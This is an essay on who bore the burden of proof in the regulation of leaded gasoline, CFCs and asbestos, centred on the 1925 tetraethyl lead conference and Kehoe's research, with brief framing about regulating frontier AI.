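# Burden of proof in the regulation of leaded gasoline, CFCs and asbestos, and its lessons for frontier AI

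## Burden of proof and the three substances

In the regulation of hazardous products, the burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence and persuade the decision-maker. Whoever bears it loses if the question stays open. In the 20th century, this duty was disputed in the regulation of three industrial products: tetraethyl lead (TEL), the additive in leaded gasoline; chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans; and asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre. Manufacturers of all three argued that governments should not regulate until someone had proved harm. The best-known version of this argument is the Kehoe rule, named after Robert Kehoe, a physician working for the lead-additive industry, who held in 1925 that the product should stay on sale until someone showed an actual hazard. Governments now face the same dispute over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose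 AI models at a given time. They have to decide whether to restrict such models only on evidence of danger or to require developers to provide evidence of safety first.

### Four questions in one phrase

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), quoted a textbook that called "burden of proof" one of the "slipperiest" terms in the law, because it has covered two separate duties. The burden of production is the obligation to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is closely balanced. A chemicals law can place these burdens on different parties by requiring a manufacturer to test a product and hand over the results, while leaving a government agency to persuade a court that the product is dangerous.

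The difference between the burden of production and the burden of persuasion was decisive in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, a miner or dockworker claiming disability benefits won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies work, puts the "burden of proof" on the proponent of a rule or order unless another statute provides otherwise. The Department argued that this meant only the burden of production, but the Court held that it meant the burden of persuasion, so claimants would lose when the evidence was evenly balanced.

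The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. Civil courts usually require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, is higher still. Regulatory statutes often use their own terms, such as a "significant" or an "unreasonable" risk, and much of the litigation over lead and asbestos was about what such terms required.

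The default is what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that a regulator, unlike a scientist, cannot leave a question open while collecting more data, because the substance has to have some legal treatment in the meantime. The special-education law in *Schaffer* had an explicit default, a "stay-put" provision that kept a child in the existing placement while parents and school argued. Defaults for products can also fall between a ban and unrestricted use. For example, toxicologists commonly divide the dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100 to get a provisional limit for people until better data arrive.

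Suppose a firm makes a new cleaning solvent. Two of five animal studies find liver damage, three find none, and nobody has studied people. A panel of toxicologists reviews the studies and cannot say whether harm is more likely than not. In country A, the solvent stays on sale because the health agency must show that it probably does harm, and cannot. Country B uses the same standard of proof but puts the burden on the firm, which cannot sell the solvent because it cannot show that it is probably harmless. Country A could also take the solvent off the market without moving the burden if its statute let the agency act on a significant risk instead of probable harm. Two studies out of five finding liver damage might well be enough to show such a risk.

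Something close to this happened in *Schaffer* itself. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities disputed the schooling their county offered him. The administrative judge first put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the county. After a federal district court moved the burden to the county, the same judge found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the party seeking relief, here the parents, and Justice O'Connor remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

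That may be true of school placements, but questions about an untested chemical are usually open. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, wrote that the United States lacked basic toxicity data for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys, food packaging and similar goods. Burdens of proof matter most in such conditions. According to the scholar Gaskins, whose account is reviewed in *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), their function is to compensate for uncertainty.

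Courts have two rules of thumb for placing the burden, and for products the two can conflict. The first puts the burden on whoever wants to change the present state of affairs. This favours the maker of a product already on the market, because the agency is then the party asking for change, but it works against the maker of a new one. The second is that a litigant should not have to establish facts peculiarly within the opponent's knowledge, and a manufacturer usually knows more about its product than anyone else. In *Schaffer*, O'Connor called this second rule the parents' most plausible argument, but she found it far from universal and thought the law already gave parents enough access to the school's information.

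Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a product's risks. A firm that must show its product is safe has a reason to investigate. If the product is presumed safe until proven otherwise, the firm may do better by not investigating, a point the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the legal scholar Arcuri.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who decides before the evidence is complete may leave a harmful product unrestricted (a false negative) or restrict a harmless one (a false positive). For a given body of evidence, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. Requiring stronger proof of harm spares more harmless products but also leaves more harmful ones unrestricted.

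Researchers try hard to avoid false positives. They start from the null hypothesis, the assumption that two things are unconnected, and give it up only on strong evidence, because a false finding would distort later work. Manufacturers who asked for scientific proof of harm were in effect asking regulators to share this preference. But while a missed effect in a laboratory slows the growth of knowledge, in a market it means people go on breathing the product. Several philosophers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia therefore want regulators to prefer false positives. Others object that anyone who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will end up with false beliefs. The usual answer is that a regulator can treat a substance as harmful for the time being without believing that it is. How strongly regulators should prefer false positives depends on how much harm each kind of error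 would do, which decision theorists can quantify.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle is a family of principles under which scientific uncertainty does not by itself justify delaying protection. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries, including the United States, adopted in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective measures. This rules out one argument for waiting, but it does not settle who bears the burden of proof or require anyone to act.

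The best-known text of the strong form is the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998. Under it, precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity threatens health or the environment, and the burden of proof falls on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It omits the qualifiers "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective". The statement doesn't set a standard of proof, but it is often misread as requiring the proponent to prove that nothing could ever go wrong. The precautionary principle has since spread well beyond chemicals. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that it is a general principle of international law and obliges states to address the risk of human extinction from AI, but they acknowledge that its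 exact legal contours are still disputed.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential case against the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He accepted the weak form as sensible, close to a truism, and useful mainly against private groups that demand unambiguous evidence of harm. Under the strong form, as he defined it, a government must regulate anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objected that this rule gives no direction, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk.

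One of Sunstein's examples was arsenic in US drinking water. A proposal to cut the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved more than a hundred lives annually, or as few as five. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that the expense would push some households onto private wells with worse contamination. If so, the strong precautionary principle forbids both the old limit and the new one. Sunstein found the same problem in nuclear power, where a ban may increase coal use, and in asbestos, where some substitutes are hazardous. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but deprives other patients of good ones. In his view, people think the principle gives guidance only because they ignore some of these risks.

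Sachs replied that Sunstein had picked an extreme definition and then refuted it. Sunstein's sources for the definition included Senate testimony by the president of Friends of the Earth, but Sachs considered them obscure and without much influence on law. Sachs's own version applies only to serious threats. It creates a presumption in favour of regulation, which the proponent of the activity can overcome by meeting a standard set by the legislature. That standard need not be zero risk, and it could even be a cost-benefit test, with the proponent doing the analysis instead of the government. The default regulation can be a warning label or a partial restriction instead of a ban.

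Sachs also gave examples of the strong form already in use. A drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine. Every US state bars people from practising medicine until they have shown their qualifications, although licensing limits the number of doctors and some 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals. Legislators chose these defaults even though they saw risks on both sides.

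Sachs has the better argument on paralysis, because these systems do reach decisions. But both scholars use drug approval as an example, and the wait for medicines does harm even though the system works. Sunstein's point still applies to whoever writes the standard, who has to count the harm done by withholding a product as well as the harm done by selling it. The principle cannot be used to calculate that harm, and Sachs did not want it applied to every risk. The weak form also seems less of a truism than Sunstein thought. The Internet Encyclopedia notes many historical cases in which there was some evidence of harm and opponents of regulation relied on the lack of conclusive proof.

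### TEL, CFCs and asbestos

TEL is a lead compound that refiners added to gasoline from 1923 to stop engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel in the cylinder. Concentrated TEL can kill the workers who make it, and nobody disputed that for long. The lasting dispute was about the much smaller amounts of lead that left the exhaust pipe as dust and entered everybody's lungs, food and soil. Lead accumulates in the body and damages the developing brain, and its effects on cognition, attention and behaviour are mostly permanent. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report harm at blood concentrations of 5 micrograms per decilitre and even lower, with no apparent safe threshold. A child with such levels has no obvious symptoms but fares somewhat worse than he or she otherwise would have. Lead also came from paint, water pipes and the solder in food cans, so a doctor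 could rarely trace a child's lead to gasoline. Because exposure was so widespread, researchers also had trouble finding an unexposed population for comparison.

CFCs came from the same chemist, Thomas Midgley of General Motors. They do not burn, they are barely toxic and they hardly react with anything, which made them excellent refrigerants, spray-can propellants and foaming agents. That stability is also what makes them dangerous. CFC molecules last for decades, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), and then gives it up again to a free oxygen atom:

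Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts. When the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published this mechanism in 1974, nobody had measured any ozone loss from CFCs. They predicted the harm from laboratory chemistry and atmospheric models, and natural swings in ozone were large enough to hide a small early decline. Waiting for a clear measurement was risky because the CFCs already in the air would go on destroying ozone for decades after production stopped.

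Asbestos is a group of silicate minerals that split into fine, strong fibres. Manufacturers put it into pipe insulation, fireproofing, cement sheets and brake linings because it resists heat and costs little. Inhaled fibres can stay in the lungs for life. They cause asbestosis, a progressive scarring of the lung, as well as lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is rare in people without asbestos exposure. The cancers usually appear decades after first exposure, often 20 to 50 years for mesothelioma. By then a worker may have changed jobs several times or retired, and a lung cancer may equally be the result of smoking. The delay also allowed a company to answer that its factories had become cleaner since the sick workers were exposed.

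| Substance | First serious warning | First major restriction | Effective end of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEL | 1922: chemist Mansfield Clark warns the US Public Health Service about lead dust on busy streets | 1973: EPA orders stepwise cuts in the lead content of US gasoline | 1996 for US road vehicles; 2021 for road vehicles worldwide; some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel |
| CFCs | 1974: Molina and Rowland publish the ozone mechanism | 1978: the United States bans most uses in spray cans | 1996 in industrialised countries and 2010 in developing ones, with small exemptions |
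| Asbestos | 1898: British factory inspectors report injury from the dust | 1931: Britain requires dust control in asbestos factories | No worldwide end; European Union ban complete in 2005; US ban on chrysotile, the last type in use there, issued in 2024 with phase-outs of up to 12 years |

Some of these dates are matters of judgment. New York banned leaded gasoline in 1924, after the deaths of TEL workers, but the ban was local and did not last. The British rules of 1931 cut dust in certain factories but left asbestos on sale, so counting only limits on the product would put the first major restriction decades later. The gap between warning and restriction is 51 years for TEL, 33 for asbestos even using the 1931 date, and four for CFCs, the only one of the three restricted before anyone had observed the harm.

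## Leaded gasoline in 1925: an offer to stop if harm was shown

TEL went on sale at a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923. No US law required its makers to test it first. In 1922 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, had asked the chairman of General Motors (GM) by letter whether the company had considered the danger to the public. Thomas Midgley replied for GM. In the answer, which Needleman and Gee quote, he said the company had thought seriously about the danger but admitted it had done no experiments. He was still confident that the average street would hold too little lead to detect.

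### The deaths and the halt in sales

The first people to die from TEL were the men who made it. DuPont manufactured the additive, GM blended it at Dayton, and Standard Oil of New Jersey built its own plant at Bayway. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, describes a process in which workers opened the reactors between batches and used shovels and boots to squeeze half-molten lead through grates. He counts seven deaths at the Dayton and DuPont plants between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924. Those deaths drew little notice, but in October 1924 five Bayway workers died within a week. The sick men hallucinated, snatched at imaginary insects and turned violent, and the story reached the front pages.

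The full toll is uncertain. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied war gases and car exhaust, estimated that 11 to 15 people had died by May 1925. His estimate appears in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), the transcript of the meeting where the companies and their critics debated the issue. At the same meeting, Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, added up the poisonings that the companies' own speakers had mentioned and got 149. She complained that no government agency had compiled a list.

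New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales after the Bayway deaths. The companies blamed careless workers, and Midgley poured a liquid he presented as TEL over his hands in front of reporters. The companies also argued that gasoline containing one part of TEL in 1,300 did not pose the same danger as the pure compound. An animal study that the federal Bureau of Mines did for GM gave this argument some support. The bureau reported on 31 October 1924 that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Public health scientists replied that it had used too few animals for too short a time, in cages too well ventilated for lead dust to collect.

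Cumming called a conference for 20 May 1925. A New York newspaper, The World, reported beforehand that criticism from disinterested scientists, especially Henderson, had led him to seek expert opinion and perhaps to order an independent study. On 5 May Ethyl stopped distributing TEL, and sales of leaded gasoline ended in most of the country. E. W. Webb of Ethyl later said the board acted when it learned that prominent scientists disagreed about whether there was a possible hazard.

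The suspension may have been the masterful public relations exercise that Nriagu (1998) describes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, but it also cost the company about a year of sales. By Webb's account, Ethyl had withdrawn its product because experts disagreed, a much lower standard for stopping sales than the one its spokesmen set two weeks later.

### The conference of 20 May 1925

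Cumming opened the conference by telling delegates it was "in no sense a legal hearing". No federal law gave the Public Health Service jurisdiction over shipments of TEL, even if the conference found it injurious. Only states and cities could restrict it. Cumming said he had been assured that such restrictions would be unnecessary if TEL proved harmful. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had full authority if gasoline were a food, and he asked the delegates to support a law letting a federal agency at least investigate and advise on other substances. Until Congress acted, the only national safeguard was a promise from the companies.

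Most of the evidence came from the companies or from studies done for them, and it was reassuring but limited. Robert Kehoe had examined 30 men who had worked with leaded gasoline or its exhaust, most of them for about two years, and found no lead poisoning. The Bureau of Mines had exposed animals to exhaust 188 times over eight months and found no stored lead. Some health officials had made their own inquiries. Henry Vaughan's department in Detroit had interviewed 170 fuel handlers with an average of 11 months' service, and Ohio's health department had heard from 11 cities. Neither department had found a case of poisoning.

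Critics found faults in much of this evidence. Kehoe had measured about as much lead in the excreta of 10 unexposed men as in those of 10 exposed men. Joseph Aub of Harvard, whose laboratory normally found no lead in unexposed people, could not corroborate the result, and his colleague David Edsall said Kehoe's work would have to be disregarded. Kehoe's guinea pig experiment lacked an unexposed control group, because he had kept treated and untreated animals in a room where the company stored returned TEL cans, and all the animals had absorbed lead. In a Bureau of Mines test with five times the commercial dose, the dust on the chamber floor was 10.5 percent lead after six months. Henderson took this as a sign of what garage floors would become, although the larger dose inflated the figure.

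The critics also did not accept that a lack of reported cases meant a lack of harm. Henderson said that not one good practising physician in a thousand would recognise a mild case of TEL poisoning. He also estimated that a person in a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours, half the daily amount that one authority thought almost certain to cause poisoning. He calculated this from carbon monoxide readings, because nobody had yet measured the lead in city air where many cars burned the new fuel. Aub calculated that treating all the country's gasoline would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year.

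Kehoe told Henderson that distribution of the gasoline "will be discontinued from that moment" if anyone could show an "actual hazard" in handling it, in the exhaust or to the public. He argued that a material so important for saving fuel should not be discarded "on the basis of opinions". He did not claim to have proved the fuel safe, and later that day he said that he did not regard his own data as conclusive.

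Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for Ethyl and its owners, put the demand more bluntly. He called TEL an "apparent gift of God" that would stretch the world's petroleum, and said the companies could not in good conscience abandon it just because some animals had died in some experiments. He said they had to be guided by "not fears but facts", and that only proof should stop the development. He then asked the Surgeon General to gather and weigh the facts, saying the companies did not know what their duty was.

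Several delegates wanted to reverse the burden of proof. M. de M. Touart, a New York physician who had seen 39 patients with signs of TEL poisoning, referred to the industry's offer and proposed instead to treat the fuel as "under suspicion" and withhold it until someone had "conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". Aub also wanted proof that the fuel was not poisonous before it went back on the market. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, wanted every possibly dangerous new chemical to be proved harmless "beyond doubt".

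Touart and Kehoe came closest to agreeing on the standard of proof, since each wanted a firm demonstration from the other side. They disagreed about who had to provide it and whether motorists could burn leaded gasoline in the meantime. The evidence in May 1925 was too thin for either side to meet its burden of proof, so the choice of default would decide the outcome.

Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial poisons, had asked for something less absolute in an article that Henderson summarised for the delegates. She wrote that TEL should stay out of general use until there was adequate information that it was not a new health hazard. She told the conference that she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even in well-run factories with medical supervision. A factory could at least be supervised, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?"

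The delegates came closest to choosing a default when they drafted their resolution. Emerson and Matthias Nicoll, New York's state health commissioner, proposed a committee of experts and a halt in distribution until it reported. Francis Patterson, an industrial hygienist from Pennsylvania, moved to strike the halt. He argued that the committee could not learn how the fuel affected filling-station workers if nobody could sell it. Emerson answered that tests on garage workers did not require sales to the whole public. Howard said he was inclined to agree that resuming sales would be a mistake, but he objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. Webb thought it unfair to force the company to do what it would do voluntarily.

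They settled on a sentence endorsing "as wise" the company's decision to suspend sales temporarily, and it passed unanimously. Leaded gasoline stayed off most of the market by the company's choice, and the conference had set no condition for its return.

### The committee's study

Cumming appointed a committee of seven professors and health officials. Kovarik suspects that some of them favoured industry, but one member, Edsall, had told the conference that the evidence showed a hazard, and another, Reid Hunt of Harvard, had warned GM about TEL before it went on sale. J. P. Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, took charge of the research on 29 June 1925 and had a full report ready by 22 December.

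The US Public Health Service explained in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) that six months was too short to expose new subjects and wait for symptoms, so Leake looked for people who had already used the fuel for a long time. He found them in southwestern Ohio, where the fuel had first come into general use and sales had continued despite the suspension. His team examined 252 men in five groups.

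| Group | Number of men | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers for the city of Dayton | 36 | Ordinary gasoline |
| Drivers for a Dayton utility company | 77 | Leaded gasoline |
| Garage workers and fuel handlers | 21 | Ordinary gasoline |
| Garage workers and fuel handlers | 57 | Leaded gasoline |
| Industrial workers | 61 | A known lead hazard |

The men who used ordinary gasoline were the controls. The industrial workers, who certainly absorbed lead, were included to check that the examinations could detect it. Leake's team counted red blood cells and looked for stippling, the dark specks that lead can produce in them. They measured lead in the men's faeces, tested the strength of their wrists and fingers, which lead can paralyse, and sampled the dust and air in garages. The utility's cars had run only on leaded gasoline since July 1923, so its drivers had at most a little over two years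 of exposure.

According to Kovarik, the researchers found some stippling but no obvious outward signs of lead poisoning. The committee referred to a "slight storage of lead". Hunt based his very low estimate of street exposure on an Ethyl laboratory test in which about 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik calls this a miscalculation, because an engine would retain lead only when it first began running on the fuel. Independent researchers in the 1960s found far higher concentrations.

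In its report, signed on 17 January 1926, the committee saw "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline of the specified composition, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. The members admitted that they had studied few people for a short time. They wrote that widespread use might create conditions very different from those in Ohio, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body could cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. They therefore said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

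The study was reasonable for its purpose. It had controls and a check on its methods, and it improved greatly on Kehoe's study of 30 men. But every subject was an adult man with a job, and the harm that later mattered most was to the brains of young children. A larger sample of garage workers would not have revealed it. The committee's wording also depended on its question, which was whether there were grounds to prohibit the fuel. It found none. If Cumming had asked whether anyone had shown the fuel to be safe for general use, the same data and caveats would have supported the answer no.

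A second conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January. The Public Health Service then drafted safety rules for the states to adopt if they wished, and sales resumed in June. The government did not continue studying the public's exposure. The Service had no money of its own for large investigations. It had already left the first animal research to the Bureau of Mines for that reason, and after 1926 it declined to fund more. Nriagu quotes Kehoe's advice that, since there was no evidence of immediate danger to the public, further research should proceed "at the expense of the industry most concerned".

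Kehoe's own laboratory took over much of the work. *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards*, by Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak, says the laboratory reported its studies to the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1925, 1927 and 1928. Kehoe's research dominated the field until the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged it in 1965. Within a few years of the committee's warning, the condition it described had come true, and nearly all US gasoline contained lead.

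### The offer as a rule

In 1998, Nriagu labeled Kehoe's position "show me the data," a phrase Kehoe never used at the conference. The historian Alan Loeb had called it the Kehoe rule, but Nriagu doubted that "rule" was the right word for something so loosely defined.

Kehoe did not say what counted as an actual hazard, so a regulator trying to apply the offer would first have had to decide. Aub considered the absorption of lead important even without symptoms, because the metal accumulates. Kehoe attached little significance to small amounts in the body if he found similar amounts in his controls. The committee then found slight storage of lead and saw no reason to prohibit the fuel. If Kehoe had named measurable lead storage in garage workers as the test, Ethyl might have had to stop in 1926.

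The offer also left open who would judge the evidence, by when, and who would pay for the research. The conference filled these gaps for a few months with a resolution that provided for seven judges, a target date of 1 January 1926 and public funds. These arrangements ended once the committee had reported. There was no date for a second review, and the party with the most to lose from a finding of harm was paying for the research. No one could have enforced the promise in court. DuPont made a similar pledge about CFCs in 1975.

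Henderson also told the conference that in 1922 the companies had written to him and, he believed, to other toxicologists about investigating TEL. The scientists had been willing if they could work freely, but the companies had dropped the matter. Webb replied that Ethyl and its predecessor had turned to the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University instead. Even so, the fuel had been on sale for two years before the companies told their critics to bring facts, and some of those facts were missing because the companies had not taken up the scientists' offers.

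Loeb's main criticism, as Nriagu reports it, is that the offer favoured Ethyl whether or not leaded gasoline was harmful. If it was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the company could keep selling it for the many years that proof would take. The public bore the whole risk of harm, because nothing in the offer obliged Ethyl to pay for harm done before it was proved. In Loeb's view, people had no more protection than the common law of nuisance already gave them, which lets neighbours sue over unreasonable interference with their property or health.

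This is right about who bore the risk, but it understates what Ethyl stood to lose. Early proof of harm would have destroyed a business in which its owners had invested heavily, and Kettering later said that GM's directors were "very much afraid" in November 1924. The offer therefore exposed the company to a loss, but that loss depended on how quickly someone proved harm, and Ethyl had considerable influence over that.

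### The case for selling it

Leaded gasoline had real benefits. Charles Kettering, who headed Ethyl at the time, explained that raising an engine's compression gets more work out of the same fuel, but that knock prevented this. He thought engines designed for the new fuel could be at least 50 percent more efficient. This was a forecast, since the cars on the road in 1925 did not have such engines, but many people feared an oil shortage, and the President had just appointed a committee on conserving petroleum. A naval officer told the conference that leaded fuel was the only satisfactory aviation gasoline he had.

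The evidence of harm to the public was also thin. Ethyl had sold about 300 million gallons in a little over two years, and nobody at the conference could name a driver or passer-by whom the exhaust had poisoned. Patterson pointed out that lead was already used in paint, batteries and hundreds of trades that nobody proposed to close. Vaughan, also president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify a health officer in banning the fuel. A regulator who had to find that harm was more likely than not would probably have allowed its sale.

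In a 1975 defence of leaded gasoline, J. F. Cole made the best-known objection to critics' demand that industry prove lead safe before its use continued. In the passage that Nriagu quotes, Cole complained that this philosophy "does not define 'proof'". He argued that nobody can be certain a substance has no ill effects, including effects not yet recognised. Judging by the measurement techniques of the day, he considered lead in gasoline safe. He accepted that ignorance was a reason for more research, but not for stringent restrictions, and he warned that society would suffer immeasurably if it applied the critics' demand widely.

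Cole was right to object to demands for absolute safety, because no chemical could meet them. Emerson's standard was "beyond doubt," and in 1924 Henderson had told the Bureau of Mines that TEL should stay off the market until there was "absolute proof" of no danger to the public. But Cole's objection does not apply to Hamilton's demand for adequate information, which a regulator could turn into a definite test, such as no measurable rise in lead in people living on busy streets after a set number of years. The objection applies equally to Kehoe, who had not said what would count as proof of an actual hazard either.

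### Alcohol and benzol

The case for selling leaded gasoline was strongest if nothing else could stop engine knock. Midgley had told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that TEL was "the only material available". At the conference, Kettering acknowledged that alcohols and some other compounds also worked, but said they did not solve the problem for the great volume of ordinary gasoline. Hamilton was "utterly unwilling" to believe that only lead would do. According to a newspaper account that Kovarik cites, the original programme had included presentations by people claiming to have substitutes, but the conference decided the subject was outside its scope.

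Howard himself supplied evidence against Midgley's claim. To make a point about other poisons in fuel, he told the delegates that 70 percent of the motor gasoline used in Baltimore in 1923 had been blended with benzol, a coal product now called benzene. A few months later, he wrote to Kettering that benzol blends prevented knock as well as or better than leaded gasoline. But benzol was not a safe alternative, because it causes a dangerous anaemia. In the Bureau of Mines tests, many of the guinea pigs exposed to high concentrations of benzol or its blends had died.

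Ethyl alcohol was the better candidate. Kovarik reports that a blend with 10 to 20 percent alcohol protected against knock as well as TEL did, and that a Commerce Department report published a week before the conference listed some two dozen industrial countries that routinely used alcohol fuel. GM knew this well, having studied alcohol since 1916, and Midgley called it "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. Kovarik concludes that the companies' statements about alternatives were untrue, as he had already argued to automotive engineers in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994).

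The documents support his claim that alternatives existed and that the companies knew of them. They are less clear on whether alcohol could have replaced lead nationwide in 1925. About a cent's worth of TEL treated a gallon of gasoline. By Kettering's figures, Americans would burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline that year, so a 10 to 20 percent blend would have required 1.2 to 2.4 billion gallons of alcohol. The Ford Motor Company told the committee's Yale member, C.-E. A. Winslow, that producers could reportedly make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. But Ford was GM's competitor, and the price doesn't show how fast supply could have grown.

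Profit was another reason to choose lead. In 1923 Midgley had calculated that GM could take a fifth of the gasoline market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Nobody outside the companies compared that with the cost of going without TEL. A slower rollout could have used alcohol or benzol blends where they were already on sale, and lead only where it was hard to replace, as in aircraft. That would have kept some of the benefit with much less lead in the streets. Winslow recommended that the search for antiknock agents with less poisonous metals, or none, "be continued intensively", but nobody acted on his recommendation.

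## Who produced the evidence on lead and asbestos

A demand for data favours whoever can choose whether to produce it. Studying a hazard takes money, time and access to exposed people, and often only the manufacturer has all three. A study's sponsor can also choose its question, its comparison group and, under some contracts, whether anyone else sees the result. When nobody has done a study, the regulator has no evidence of harm, which is easy to mistake for evidence of safety. Under the Kehoe rule, the product stays on sale whether or not the regulator makes that mistake.

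Evidence can be missing or disputed for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. If nobody did the research, a duty to test would have helped. If a company withheld its results, the remedy is a duty to disclose. If researchers honestly disagreed about public results, neither duty would have settled the matter, and the outcome depended on the standard of proof. Concealment describes the history of asbestos much better than that of lead, where the larger problem was research that nobody did, although both histories are often told as stories of concealment.

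### Kehoe's threshold

Kehoe directed the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati from 1930 to 1965, and for most of that time he was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. His laboratory did most of the work on lead in the general environment, and makers and distributors of lead additives paid for it. In a letter to the university's president, which Nriagu quotes, Kehoe called the laboratory "the only source of new information on this subject".

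Kehoe's scientific case began with the finding that almost everyone had lead in their body. Aub and other specialists had believed that people without industrial exposure had none, but Kehoe's more sensitive methods found it in ordinary food, urine and blood. Kehoe (1961), in *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, called people "normal" if they were not definitely ill and had no occupational or other special exposure. He acknowledged that solder, insecticides and car exhaust added to their lead intake, but held that a considerable part of it came naturally from soil and water.

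Kehoe then measured how much lead people took in and excreted, in balance studies that began in the late 1930s. Young men set aside an exact duplicate of everything they ate and drank and collected all their urine and faeces, in some cases for more than four years. In the U.S. Senate's *Hearings Before the Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution* (1966), Kehoe reported that the average adult swallowed a little under 0.3 milligrams of lead a day, absorbed less than a tenth of it, and excreted about as much as he took in. He concluded that ordinary adults were in equilibrium with the lead around them.

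Kehoe also fed volunteers extra lead to see when they would stop excreting as much as they took in. Those on larger doses accumulated lead steadily. One man, on the smallest extra dose of 0.3 milligrams a day, accumulated about 12 milligrams in a year and a half, a result at the edge of statistical significance. From these experiments, and largely from this one man's results, Kehoe inferred that a healthy young adult could swallow about 0.5 milligrams a day for life without storing a significant amount, provided the lead in the air did not rise much.

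The last part of the case was a toxic threshold of 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. Kehoe said he had never seen lead poisoning begin below that level in a child or an adult. The average American had about 25 micrograms, so the public seemed to have a wide margin of safety. But he defined poisoning as signs of illness that a skilled physician could detect, so a child whom lead had made slightly slower at school would not have counted.

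The main flaw in Kehoe's studies was in the comparison groups. Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that Kehoe's first controls worked in the Dayton TEL plant but did not handle the compound. After critics objected that these men had absorbed lead too, Kehoe travelled to a farming village on the Mexican plateau and found lead again, but the villagers cooked in lead-glazed pottery. Dust and reagents in the laboratories of the time also contained lead, which raised every reading.

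Pollution looks smaller when it is measured against a baseline that is itself contaminated. Blood samples from Mexican villagers, which Kehoe's laboratory later analysed, averaged about 20 micrograms of lead per 100 grams, compared with 25 in the average American. If the villagers' level was natural, modern American life had added only about 5 micrograms. But the geochemist Clair Patterson later estimated that the natural level was below 1 microgram, which would mean that at least 24 of the 25 micrograms came from human activity.

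Kehoe disclosed the lead glaze in 1933, with analyses of the pots, and argued that well-used dishes released almost no lead. Anyone could have challenged that argument in print, but few people outside industry had the money or methods to test it.

### Patterson's estimate

Patterson, of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes in rocks and meteorites. The samples held so little lead that a trace of dust could ruin a measurement, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents. In the process he learned how much industrial lead there was in the environment.

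In 1965 he estimated that Americans typically carried about 100 times as much lead as their bodies would hold in an unpolluted world. He had no unpolluted people to measure, so he reasoned from chemistry. Plants take up calcium more readily than heavier metals, and the animals that eat them do the same, so the ratio of calcium to lead should rise at each step of the food chain. To estimate by how much, Patterson, in *Lead Pollution*, used barium, a heavy metal whose ratio to calcium he could observe. He put the ratio of calcium to lead at 2,000 to 1 in soil, 12,000 to 1 in uncontaminated plants and 500,000 to 1 in uncontaminated mammals. An adult's body holds roughly a kilogram of calcium, so its natural lead content would be about

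1,000 g ÷ 500,000 = 0.002 g, or 2 milligrams.

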